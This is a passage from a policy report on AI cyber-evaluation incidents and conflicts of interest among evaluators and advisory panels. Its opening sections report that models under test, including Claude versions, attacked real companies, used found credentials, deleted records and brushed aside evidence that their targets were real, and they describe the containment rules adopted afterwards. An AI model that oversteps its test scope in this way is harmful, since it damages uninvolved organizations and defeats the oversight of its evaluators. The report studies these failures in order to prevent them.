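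- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

According to its prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the misconfiguration. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, and nobody was watching the runs closely enough to notice. Claude mostly used simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

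| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic began its review and stopped all cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identified the three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organizations, though it could not initially reach one of them |
| 29 July | Irregular notified OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic published its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI published its account |
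| 5 August | Meta disclosed its incident |
| Later in August | Irregular published its account |
| 9 September | Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident |

OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a basic flaw in a real website, again because the site shared its name with the fictional target. The model then found credentials for the site and used them. Cyber Daily's *O for a muse of fire* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a person familiar with the matter as saying the model also changed the hacked company's internal systems. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) gives the date of Meta's disclosure in a letter demanding answers from the company.

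Anthropic's first account, from July, was incomplete. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The original search had relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records during its attack, which the July account does not mention.

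Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to model misalignment. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. It regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The July explanation was more favorable to a company that sells Claude, but haste is the simplest explanation for the mistake, and Anthropic corrected it within six weeks. Evaluators and developers should publish the basic facts quickly and label any early explanation as provisional.

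AISI had a separate accident in the same period. It had deliberately given models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day.

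### What Irregular disclosed

Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers chose a fictional company name that matched a real domain, which it attributes to "human oversight". It disabled the evaluation, reviewed the logs and expanded manual review, and it plans a white paper on running such tests safely. Co-founder Omer Nevo acknowledges in Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve* that the company has more work to do.

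Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. This fits Anthropic's figures, since 6 in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. But Irregular says it typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release. At Anthropic's rate, ten projects of 5,000 runs each would produce about two break-ins.

Irregular's account is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's on how many scenarios were involved. Irregular wrote that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario and that the later disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic reported that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may have meant only that OpenAI's and Meta's incidents came from the scenario in which Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name, but its post doesn't explain the PyPI attack or the scan of 9,000 targets.

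The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that the company declined to say whether any other clients were affected. Irregular's later post still gave no total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". He also pointed out that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. He is right about both, but the article seems mistaken in stating that the post did not say whether anyone had notified the affected third parties, since Irregular wrote that it had made sure they were notified.

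### How a shared supplier changes the incentives

Industry executives told Calcalist that Irregular is a key infrastructure provider whose failures can affect several AI companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly treats the incidents as a supply-chain problem.

Sharing a supplier probably made the developers more likely to disclose. Irregular warned OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. If each developer had built its own test environment, OpenAI would have learned much less from Anthropic's discovery. Once Anthropic had publicly named Irregular, journalists could also ask the supplier's other customers whether the same thing had happened to them. That made it riskier to stay silent, and disclosure was less embarrassing because another company had already come forward.

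The supplier has different incentives, because each new disclosure makes its record look worse and it owes confidentiality to every customer. Irregular waited to publish its post until after its customers' statements, out of respect for their processes. That courtesy is reasonable, but it means a customer that never disclosed an incident could keep the supplier quiet about it indefinitely.

Only the supplier can count incidents across all its customers, so when Irregular declines to give a total, nobody else can. Anthropic, for example, can search 481 million of its own transcripts without learning anything about Meta's.

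Developers also need the supplier for their next round of tests, which gives them a reason to be lenient with it. Calcalist's *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents put Israeli AI security startup Irregular at center* notes that OpenAI did not place responsibility on Irregular, and that Anthropic chose to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Dependence could explain this, but so could a common engineering practice that Anthropic cites, reviewing accidents without assigning blame.

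None of this is evidence of a cover-up. The first two organizations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusions, so it could probably have stayed silent. Irregular's reticence could reflect its unfinished audit, legal advice or its duties to customers. Whatever the reason, a funder can use the contract to require a total.

AISI's report shows how much more an evaluator can disclose. The Record notes that AISI named the models, counted the incidents, gave the times of detection and promised an independent review. AISI has no paying customers to protect, although it depends on developers for access to their models.

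Sometimes the organization affected by an incident discloses it. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents in a third-party evaluation involving Trajectory Labs probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff, without reaching private data. But an organization can only report an attack it notices, so evaluators can't leave disclosure to the victims.

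### Telling a government first

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

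Anthropic had handled less dangerous results differently. In July 2026, it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little reason for secrecy.

Ordinary coordinated disclosure doesn't work well for a weakness in the mathematics of a method, because no single maintainer can fix it. Everyone who uses the method has to switch to another, which can take years. A government can speed this up. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US systems to switch faster, and eight large technology companies supported the request.

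The NSA both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, and GCHQ has the same two jobs for Britain. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. An intelligence agency that had stored such data itself could use the new weaknesses to decrypt it. It would also benefit from a long gap between the private report and the public warning, since its targets would keep using the weak methods.

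The public warning is good evidence that defense was an important consideration in this case, because it encourages foreign targets to switch as well. But Anthropic and OpenAI have not said which agencies received the details. The discovery dates are also secret, so outsiders cannot tell how long those agencies had the information before the public did. An offensive agency may have used that time, though nothing published shows that one did.

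Secrecy also made the warnings hard to interpret. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two common methods. But US officials said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo and colleagues report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Earlier that week, independent cryptographers had assessed a separate attack on the newer standards, found by Anthropic's models, and judged it impractical. The public has no comparable assessment of the withheld weaknesses.

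A company in this position has good reason to tell its government early. It could also tell a few independent cryptographers and a defensive agency in another country on the same day. It could leave a dated list of who received what with someone outside government, who would publish it once most users have switched. These steps would make it much harder for any one agency to control the timing. Telling more people would also increase the risk of a leak, so the group should stay small.

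The government doesn't need to hear about an ordinary software flaw before the maintainer does. The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI also weaken any argument for keeping such a flaw quiet, because a foreign developer's model may find it next. Both companies make a similar point, noting that American labs are not the only ones doing this research.

### Deciding which findings to withhold

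ISED recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. It advises withholding dangerous test data, detailed methods for defeating a model's safeguards, and test questions that could end up in a future model's training data. In place of the data, an evaluator can explain how it built and checked the test. This is sensible, but for cyber tests a funder should divide the trusted bodies further, because a defensive agency and an agency that buys exploits are both part of a government but would use a list of working attacks very differently.

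A developer's power over publication also affects how much readers can learn from a report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review and made no redactions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers would never see one that Anthropic had vetoed. The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could still redact nonpublic information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

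By 9 September, Anthropic had signed a separate agreement that gives METR wide-ranging access to investigate the test incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

### Rules for a funder to adopt

The deadlines below are judgments, but evaluators have already met some of them.

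#### Use of access

The evaluator names everyone who will have access to the model. These people use the model only for the agreed test, and they can't trade on what they learn or pass it to other clients, the parent company or investors. None of them works on an offensive contract from the start of the test until the developer has released the model and maintainers have fixed the flaws it found. The developer cancels all credentials on the last day of the test and confirms this in writing, which deals with the leftover access that worried RUSI's researchers.

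The test environment needs rules too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- Run the test in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and check the seal before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision.
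- Confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target may look elsewhere.
- Tell the model which targets are in scope, and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may be false.
- Monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes out of scope.

Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, and AISI deliberately allowed it. For such tests, the evaluator should get the funder's approval first and have someone ready to stop the run. Anthropic's list covers containment but sets no deadlines for reporting an accident, so a funder has to add them.

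#### Software flaws

The evaluator reports each confirmed flaw to the maintainer within five working days and publishes after 90 days unless they agree on another date. If the maintainer doesn't respond, the evaluator goes to a public coordination center. It never sells the flaw, and none of its other customers sees it before a fix is available. A government body that takes part in the test may learn of the flaw, but it can't delay the report to the maintainer. If a security clearance or another contract could prevent the evaluator from reporting a flaw, it has to tell the funder before the test begins.

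#### Incidents

If a model reaches a real system, the evaluator stops the test and tells the affected organization within one working day of confirming what happened. Within two days, it warns every customer that used the same environment, as Irregular did with OpenAI. It publishes the basic facts within 14 days. Anthropic published its incidents six days after identifying them, and AISI published seven days after detection.

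The public notice gives the dates, the models, the number of runs and organizations affected, and whatever is known about the cause. It also gives the total number of incidents across all the evaluator's customers. A customer can ask the evaluator to leave out its name, but it can't keep its incidents out of the total or delay the notice.

#### Withheld material

The evaluator keeps a list of everything it or the developer removes from the report, with the reason, who asked for the removal and a date for reconsidering it. A reviewer with no offensive customers and no ties to the developer reads the complete version and states publicly whether the missing material would change the conclusions. If the law prevents the reviewer from seeing some of it, the reviewer should say so in the statement. Terms like OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal models would be acceptable only if the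 reviewer could still see the results and say publicly that something was missing.

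## Seating an advisory panel

Many of the rules so far leave decisions to the funder, such as which threats to test or whether "limited assistance" fairly describes a result. Few funders have the staff to make these decisions alone, so they appoint panels of outside experts. But the people who understand exploits best will often have the same ties as the evaluators. A conflicted panel can do more damage than a conflicted evaluator, because its decisions affect every evaluator the funder pays.

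### What a panel decides

A panel that sets threat priorities decides which dangers get tested. If it puts espionage ahead of extortion, evaluators who know military hacking will get more of the work. A panel that approves scenarios reviews the threat model and the fixed list of tests before an evaluator runs the tests. Panels also choose between grant applications, and a member may be judging a business partner or a rival. A panel may also have to settle disagreements between an evaluator and a developer about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

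Conflicts of interest are easiest to spot in grant decisions, because the applicants' names are on the forms. They are much harder to spot when a panel sets threat priorities, because there are no applicants. A company that sells browser protection, for example, may still gain a lot if the panel ranks browser exploits first.

An institute should have different members approve the scenarios and settle disputes about the results. If one group did both, its members would be judging complaints about results from scenarios they had approved, which GAO would probably call impaired objectivity.

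### The US rules, step by step

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), passed in 1972, governs most panels of outsiders that advise US agencies. A private funder doesn't have to follow it, but it is a useful model because agencies have used it for so long. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) describes how it works at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose committees advise on whether to approve drugs. The usual steps are:

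1. The agency writes a charter for the committee and chooses members who together give a fair balance of viewpoints.
2. It decides in what capacity each outsider will serve. Someone who gives their own expert judgment usually becomes a special government employee, a temporary official who has to obey federal ethics law. A representative speaks for an outside group, such as an industry.
3. Before a meeting, each expert discloses any financial interests connected with the topic, including those of a spouse, dependent child or business partner. They also disclose relationships that might make them look partial.
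4. Ethics staff compare the disclosures with the agenda. A criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 208, forbids experts to take part in a matter that could affect those financial interests. It also covers the interests of their employer and of anyone with whom they are negotiating a job.
5. If there is a conflict, the agency excludes the expert or grants a waiver. Section 208(b)(1) allows a waiver if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the expert's work. Section 208(b)(3), which applies only to special government employees on FACA committees, allows one if the need for the expert outweighs the potential conflict.
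6. If the expert has no financial conflict but might look partial, the agency can still let them take part when its need for them outweighs a reasonable person's doubts.
7. The committee normally meets in public, but the agency can close a session that deals with classified material.

Waivers are rare in practice. The FDA's two committees on opioids sent 496 invitations for 17 meetings between June 2018 and May 2025. Conflict-of-interest checks led to 15 recusals, seven authorizations for members who might look partial, and one waiver. The waiver went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms, which was less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate.

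The FDA must publish the size and nature of a waived interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting, which gives critics time to object. But it doesn't publish its authorizations for people to serve despite the appearance of a conflict, and GAO found that it doesn't explain to the public how it identifies a financial conflict. The FDA withdrew its ten-step guide in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026. A funder should publish its method for identifying conflicts before it appoints anyone, since otherwise nobody can tell whether it treats its favorite experts like everyone else.

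#### Experts and representatives

Industry representatives on FDA advisory committees don't vote, and the agency's conflict-of-interest rules don't apply to them. This is reasonable because everyone knows they represent industry. A funder could seat an exploit seller on the same terms to explain what buyers want and how the trade works. Problems start when a panel presents someone who speaks for an employer as an independent expert.

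Members who represent the public can have industry ties too. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked at 234 FDA committee meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group took money from the company whose drug was under review. Many of these ties were not mentioned at the meeting. The FDA's disclosure form may partly explain this, because the relevant section is called "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form and doesn't explicitly mention organizations. A funder that seats someone from a digital rights group or a think tank should ask who pays for the group.

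#### Broad advice

US law restricts broad advice less than specific decisions. An ethics regulation lets a special government employee on a federal advisory committee advise on general policy that affects their employer, if it does so only as part of a wider class. An employee of an exploit seller could therefore probably help the committee set threat priorities, as long as the decision affected all exploit sellers alike. A funder shouldn't copy this exception, because an industry's shared interest can do the most harm when a panel sets threat priorities.

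### Unavoidable conflicts at the National Academies

The National Academies are private institutions that write reports on science and policy for the US government. FACA has a separate section for them, and their conflict policy follows it closely. The policy treats an interest as a conflict if it could significantly impair a member's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. A person with a relevant conflict can't serve unless the Academies determine that the conflict is unavoidable and disclose it promptly and publicly.

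The "unavoidable" test could easily become a formality in a field with so few specialists. A funder that borrows it should record whom else it considered and why they were unsuitable, and ask whether the conflicted specialist could give evidence to the panel instead of joining it. In most cases they could, because a panel needs an exploit broker's knowledge only briefly and doesn't need the broker's vote.

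Like AEF-1's employment question, the Academies' policy covers current interests but not past ones. The five-year work history in the hiring rule above would fill this gap.

The National Academies distinguish conflicts of interest from strong opinions. *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, their chapter on the FDA's committees, uses "intellectual bias" to mean that a member may already be too convinced of a position. Disclosing investments won't reveal this bias, and excluding everyone with a firm opinion would leave a panel of people who had thought little about the subject, so it is better to seat people who disagree with one another.

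### The EU and UN panels on AI

The European Union has a scientific panel to help enforce its AI Act. The panel can warn the EU's AI Office about serious risks from AI models and advises on how to evaluate them. It has 60 experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, and the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* dates their appointment to 1 June 2026.

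*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the panel's experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models (Article 10). During their two-year term, they can't work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The ban doesn't mention defense or cyber companies. It could apply to a defense company that also supplies AI systems covered by the AI Act, but not to a broker that sells only exploits.

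Article 10 also gives experts a broader duty to declare any interest that could compromise their independence, or that people could reasonably think might do so, including relevant facts about close family. An expert with a contract from a military cyber command should therefore declare it. The Commission publishes the declarations and considers possible conflicts when it assigns work, so the expert could be excluded from a particular task because of the contract but remain on the panel.

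According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), the October 2024 draft would have required experts to have no conflicts of interest. The narrower ban that replaced it is easier to apply, and the draft might have excluded most people with practical experience. But the change also left the Commission free to seat someone who sells to the offensive market.

The regulation handles dual roles better than most. If the Commission hires a panel member to evaluate a model, it must consider whether this would affect the member's other work for the panel and, if so, reassign that work. The Commission also keeps a reserve list of qualified experts who can replace a member who leaves.

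The United Nations has a separate 40-member scientific panel on AI. The resolution that created it (UN General Assembly, 2025) requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest when they are nominated and to keep doing so if appointed, including financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality. The clause isn't limited to ties with AI developers, so it also covers defense and cyber interests, but it doesn't specify which interests would disqualify anyone.

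During the negotiations, an early draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged disclosure of "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The next draft (2025) and the final text made disclosure compulsory but dropped those three adjectives. A funder can make disclosure compulsory and state that it includes potential and perceived conflicts.

The Digital Watch Observatory's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. A tie to a government may involve no money, so a form that asked only about shares and fees could miss it. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* objects to the panel's support from three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. It also contrasts the European Medicines Agency,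 which puts members' disclosure forms in a searchable database, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them.

| Rules | Ties that exclude a member | Do they cover a military or exploit customer? |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 208 | A financial interest that the matter could affect, unless the agency grants a waiver | Yes, if the advice could affect the member's or employer's finances |
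| National Academies | A relevant current conflict, unless it is unavoidable and public | Yes, while the tie lasts |
| EU scientific panel | A job with an AI provider, or a contract that could affect independence | Only through disclosure and the assignment of tasks, unless the customer is also an AI provider |
| UN scientific panel | None named in the conflict clause | Only through disclosure |

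### Do financial ties change how panel members vote?

The best evidence comes from the FDA's drug committees, whose members vote in public on questions such as whether a drug works. Pham-Kanter (2014) studied 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011, covering 1,168 questions at 379 meetings. She used a statistical model to estimate whether members with financial ties were more likely to vote for the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review.

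| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with members who had no ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the sponsor | 1.49 times | 0.03 |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times | 0.48 |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 times | 0.005 |

Odds are easy to misread. If members without ties voted for the sponsor half the time, members tied only to the sponsor would do so about 60% of the time, and members on its advisory board about 83%. The 60% estimate is consistent with the figure of 10 percentage points that Kanter gave in a later talk, as reported in AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*.

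Members tied to several companies voted much like members with no ties. This may be because favoring one client would hurt another, or because companies compete to hire the best experts, who may also be the most independent. Members with several ties may still have been biased, since the estimate of 1.16 is slightly in the sponsor's favor and the study could have missed a small effect.

The study also can't show that payments changed anyone's views. A company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already like its drug. This hardly matters to a funder choosing a panel, because a member who favors the sponsor is a problem either way.

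The Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) reports that two earlier studies found no significant link between conflicts and votes, though they had far less data. A later study, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when it used the FDA's narrow measure of a conflict. With a broader measure, conflicted members were less likely to vote for approval. The study also found that expertise and other personal characteristics mattered more than conflicts. The average effect of a tie is therefore probably small, but the advisory board result suggests that some ties have a large effect.

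An evaluator or panelist's ties to several customers are reassuring only when those customers' interests conflict. Rival drug companies, for example, want opposite things from a vote on one company's drug. But three agencies that all buy exploits may want the same thing from a vote on AI hacking tests, in which case a panelist who sells to all three has three reasons to lean the same way.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

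President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021 to investigate major hacks, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. About half its members were senior federal officials, including the NSA's head of cybersecurity. The others came from the private sector and included Google's head of security engineering and a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike.

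The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) sets out the Board's ethics rules. Private members served in a personal capacity as special government employees and filed detailed financial disclosures. A member had to step aside if a review examined their employer's products or a competitor's. Before the Board investigated how Chinese hackers had broken into Microsoft's email service in 2023, government lawyers recused four members and cleared twelve. In *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024), Silvers, the Board's chair, explains that the deputy chair stepped aside because she worked at Google, a direct competitor of Microsoft.

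#### The criticism

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a hearing on whether this was enough. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, complained that every member had another full-time job. She argued that if plane crashes were investigated the same way, the investigators would include Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta executive. John Miller, a lawyer for an industry group, said that some technology companies valued what security firms know about attackers, while others worried that a handful of firms would judge their rivals.

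Representative Andrew Garbarino made a similar case. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Garbarino Urges Trump Administration to Examine Cyber Safety Review Board’s Efficacy* (2025) quotes his view that nobody can guarantee that the Board's part-time members will set aside their employers' interests. He also objected that neither Congress nor the public could see how the Board chose its members or decided on recusals, and he expected companies to share less information with a board that included their competitors.

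#### The defense

Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told the Senate hearing that a board whose members had no possible conflicts would be too disconnected from the systems it investigated to be of much use. He wanted the board to have a core of full-time members, with similarly skilled substitutes for anyone who stepped aside.

The Microsoft review is the strongest evidence in the Board's favor. Silvers says that Microsoft cooperated fully and that at least four other cloud companies answered questions. The Board concluded that the break-in was preventable, and Microsoft then tied part of its executives' pay to security. The Board also got Microsoft to correct a public explanation of the hack that the company knew it couldn't support. Still, a competitor would also want a harsh report on Microsoft, so the harshness doesn't show that the Board was independent. The recusals are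 better evidence of independence, but they would have been more convincing if the Board had published the reasons for each one.

Companies did become reluctant to share information, but apparently not for the reason Garbarino expected. Government Executive's *Senators urge DHS to reinstate disbanded cyber review board* (2025) reports that during the Board's next investigation, into Chinese hacking of phone companies, some of those companies told CISA they would withhold details because the Board was part of CISA. Greene (2025), in *What’s Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, also describes this problem and calls the link to CISA perhaps the biggest mistake in the Board's design. He helped design the Board and later served on it, so he has some stake in defending the idea, but here he is criticizing his own work. A funder's panel should therefore have its own staff and files, separate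 from those of any agency that handles incidents or buys exploits.

Greene also reports that recusals were frequent and that the Board couldn't easily add voting members to replace those who were recused. The four recusals in the Microsoft case removed a quarter of the members. A security panel should expect similar losses and appoint reserves in advance, as the EU does.

The Board never finished the phone company investigation. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory boards, as Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reports, and by September it had not appointed new members to this Board. Members who can lose their seats at any time may hesitate to annoy whoever appointed them. A funder should give its panelists fixed terms and remove them only for stated reasons.

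### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 as an advisory body. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its other members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in several AI startups while chairing the commission. The commission's final report, published in 2021, recommended a large increase in federal spending on AI.

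Critics objected that Schmidt was leading a body that advised the government to spend more on a field he had invested in, and that the public hadn't been told about his investments at the time. In the commission's defense, Congress had wanted people who knew the industry, and CNBC found no indication that Schmidt had broken any ethics rule. He was also one of 15 commissioners, and advice to spend more on AI in general doesn't steer money to a particular startup. After a privacy group sued, a court ruled in 2020 that FACA applied to the commission, which made it somewhat more open.

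None of this shows that the investments affected the advice. Many people with no money in AI also wanted the government to spend more on it. But recusal, which worked reasonably well for the Cyber Safety Review Board, would not have worked here. A board that investigates one company at a time can send a competitor out of the room, but nearly everything the commission discussed concerned AI, so an investor in the whole field would have had to step aside from nearly all of its work. When a tie covers a panel's entire subject, the funder can ask the person to sell the investment or hear them as a witness instead. It certainly shouldn't make them chair, since the chair influences the agenda and the wording of the report.

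ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* quotes a critic of a later government panel, the AI Safety and Security Board. The critic pointed out that nearly all its members led private companies, and that developers of closed models had an incentive to recommend against open ones "for 'safety reasons'". The board needed different members to be balanced, because everyone already knew where the existing ones worked and disclosure wouldn't have helped much.

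### A procedure for a funder's panel

The numbers below are judgments, and a small funder could reasonably use a smaller panel.

#### Disclosure

Candidates complete the funder's form before appointment and update it before every meeting. It covers their ties over the past five years, those of close family, any negotiations about future jobs, and the main donors to any organization they help run. It has separate questions about AI developers, defense and intelligence bodies, exploit sellers and security companies, because the FDA's experience suggests that people overlook a general question at the end of a form. Someone who works for the funder rather than the panel then grades each tie as minor, moderate or serious, using the earlier grading table. Given Pham-Kanter's result, a current paid seat on an interested company's advisory board counts as serious however small the fee.

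#### Voting limits

A member with a minor tie takes part normally. The limits on other members depend on what the panel is deciding:

| Decision | Moderate tie | Serious tie |
|---|---|---|
| Threat priorities | Speaks and votes, with the tie noted in the record | Speaks but doesn't vote |
| Scenario approval | Speaks but doesn't vote | Answers questions, then leaves |
| Grants | Leaves for any application the tie affects | Takes no part in the round |
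| Disputed findings | Answers questions, then leaves | Gives written evidence only |

The funder may waive a limit only if it can't find anyone else with the necessary knowledge. It publishes the waiver and its reasons 15 days before the meeting, as the FDA does. It never waives the limits on grants or disputed findings, because a witness can supply the knowledge in those cases.

#### Balance

A panel of nine has at most three members with current offensive or defense customers and at most two with current ties to AI developers. At least two members protect ordinary organizations such as hospitals or schools, and at least one is an expert in test design or statistics who doesn't work in security. The chair has no moderate or serious ties. The funder also appoints three reserves, including one exploit specialist without current buyers. A vote counts only if at least six eligible members take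 part.

Suppose the panel has to settle a dispute over whether a model can reliably break into a fully protected browser. Two members have contracts with agencies that buy exploits, and a third consults for the developer. All three answer questions and leave, and the reserve exploit specialist joins the remaining six. The panel then votes four to three that the model has crossed the threshold. Any one of the three who left could have changed the outcome by voting. Close votes aren't unusual, since Kanter and Mankowitz cite a finding that at least 60% of FDA committee votes are not unanimous.

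#### The public record

For each decision, the panel publishes the question, the result, how each member voted, who stepped aside and why, and the minority's reasons. *2016 AHA/ACC Guideline on the Management of Patients* (Gerhard-Herman, Gornik and colleagues, 2016), a heart guideline, has a good format for disclosing members' interests. A table lists each committee member's consulting work, shareholdings and research funding next to the sections on which the member could not vote. The vice chair, for example, had ownership interests in two companies and could not vote on several sections. Readers can check the recusals against the ties themselves. A funder can publish ranges instead of exact sums, which protects members' privacy while still showing whether an interest is large.

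#### Members with classified work

Candidates who can't name a customer or describe what they do for it disclose the tie in the way the hiring rule above requires. They also state roughly what share of their income comes from the customer and whether it would gain or lose from the panel's decisions. A cleared ethics officer from a body that neither buys exploits nor carries out offensive operations then checks the details. The public record would carry a sentence such as "consults for a government body with an interest in offensive cyber tools; did not vote on scenarios". If the candidate can't give these details, or nobody suitable can check them, the funder treats the tie as serious.

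Members may also know something classified that bears on a decision. Wheeler argued against using classified material, because requiring clearances would shrink the pool of investigators and secrecy would reduce trust. The Cyber Safety Review Board, however, required every member to be eligible for a clearance and showed them classified material in secure rooms, though Silvers says the great majority of what it considered was unclassified. For a funder's panel, it is enough for a few members to have clearances, as long as they don't all come from the same agency.

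When a cleared panel member relies on classified knowledge, at least one other cleared member with no tie to the source should examine it. The panel should then vote twice, once before the cleared members explain how the material affects their judgment and once after, and publish both results. If the result changes, the panel should record that it depends on information the public can't see.

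## Setting payment, assignment and contract terms

A funder that knows about an evaluator's ties has to decide whether to turn the evaluator away, limit its role in the test, or hire it on ordinary terms and disclose the ties to readers. The funder also has to settle who chooses the evaluator, who pays it, and what happens if its business changes during the work.

### Five remedies, from exclusion to disclosure

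| Remedy | How it works | When it is proportionate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the evaluator | The firm takes no part | The tie is serious and bears directly on the result, and another competent firm is available | The funder loses the firm's skill |
| Split the work | The firm writes tasks or explains attacks, and someone else chooses the scenarios and judges the results | The tie is serious but the skill is rare | The firm still influences the tasks it writes |
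| Wall off staff | Testers can't share information with colleagues on offensive contracts | The danger is what the firm learns, not what it concludes | The firm keeps its interest in the result |
| Add a second evaluator | Another firm repeats or reviews the work | The tie is moderate, or the result matters a great deal | It costs more, and the second firm may have the same customers |
| Disclose only | The report describes the tie | The tie is minor | Readers can't tell how much to adjust for it |

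The table lists remedies from most to least restrictive for the evaluator, which isn't quite the same as from most to least effective. A wall between teams restricts a firm more than a second evaluator does, but GAO considered walls nearly useless against biased judgment. If a funder worries that a firm will play down a result, it should pay for a second evaluator before a wall. The remedies also combine well. A firm that writes tasks under a split arrangement will usually need a wall too, since it may learn about flaws while writing the tasks.

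An evaluator that won't promise to report the flaws it finds, or whose other contracts prevent it from reporting them, shouldn't test a model that may find zero-days, regardless of how the evaluator's ties are graded.

Splitting the work will probably be the usual response to serious ties, because the field is so small. Irregular's income from the developers it tests is probably a serious tie by the earlier grading, but a funder that excluded the firm would lose one of the few teams with long experience of these tests. The funder could let Irregular run the tests and have someone else interpret them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests subcontracting and consortia for audits that need more expertise than one organization has. Either arrangement would work for a split, as long as the firm without the conflict leads the team and signs the findings.

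### How credit ratings failed

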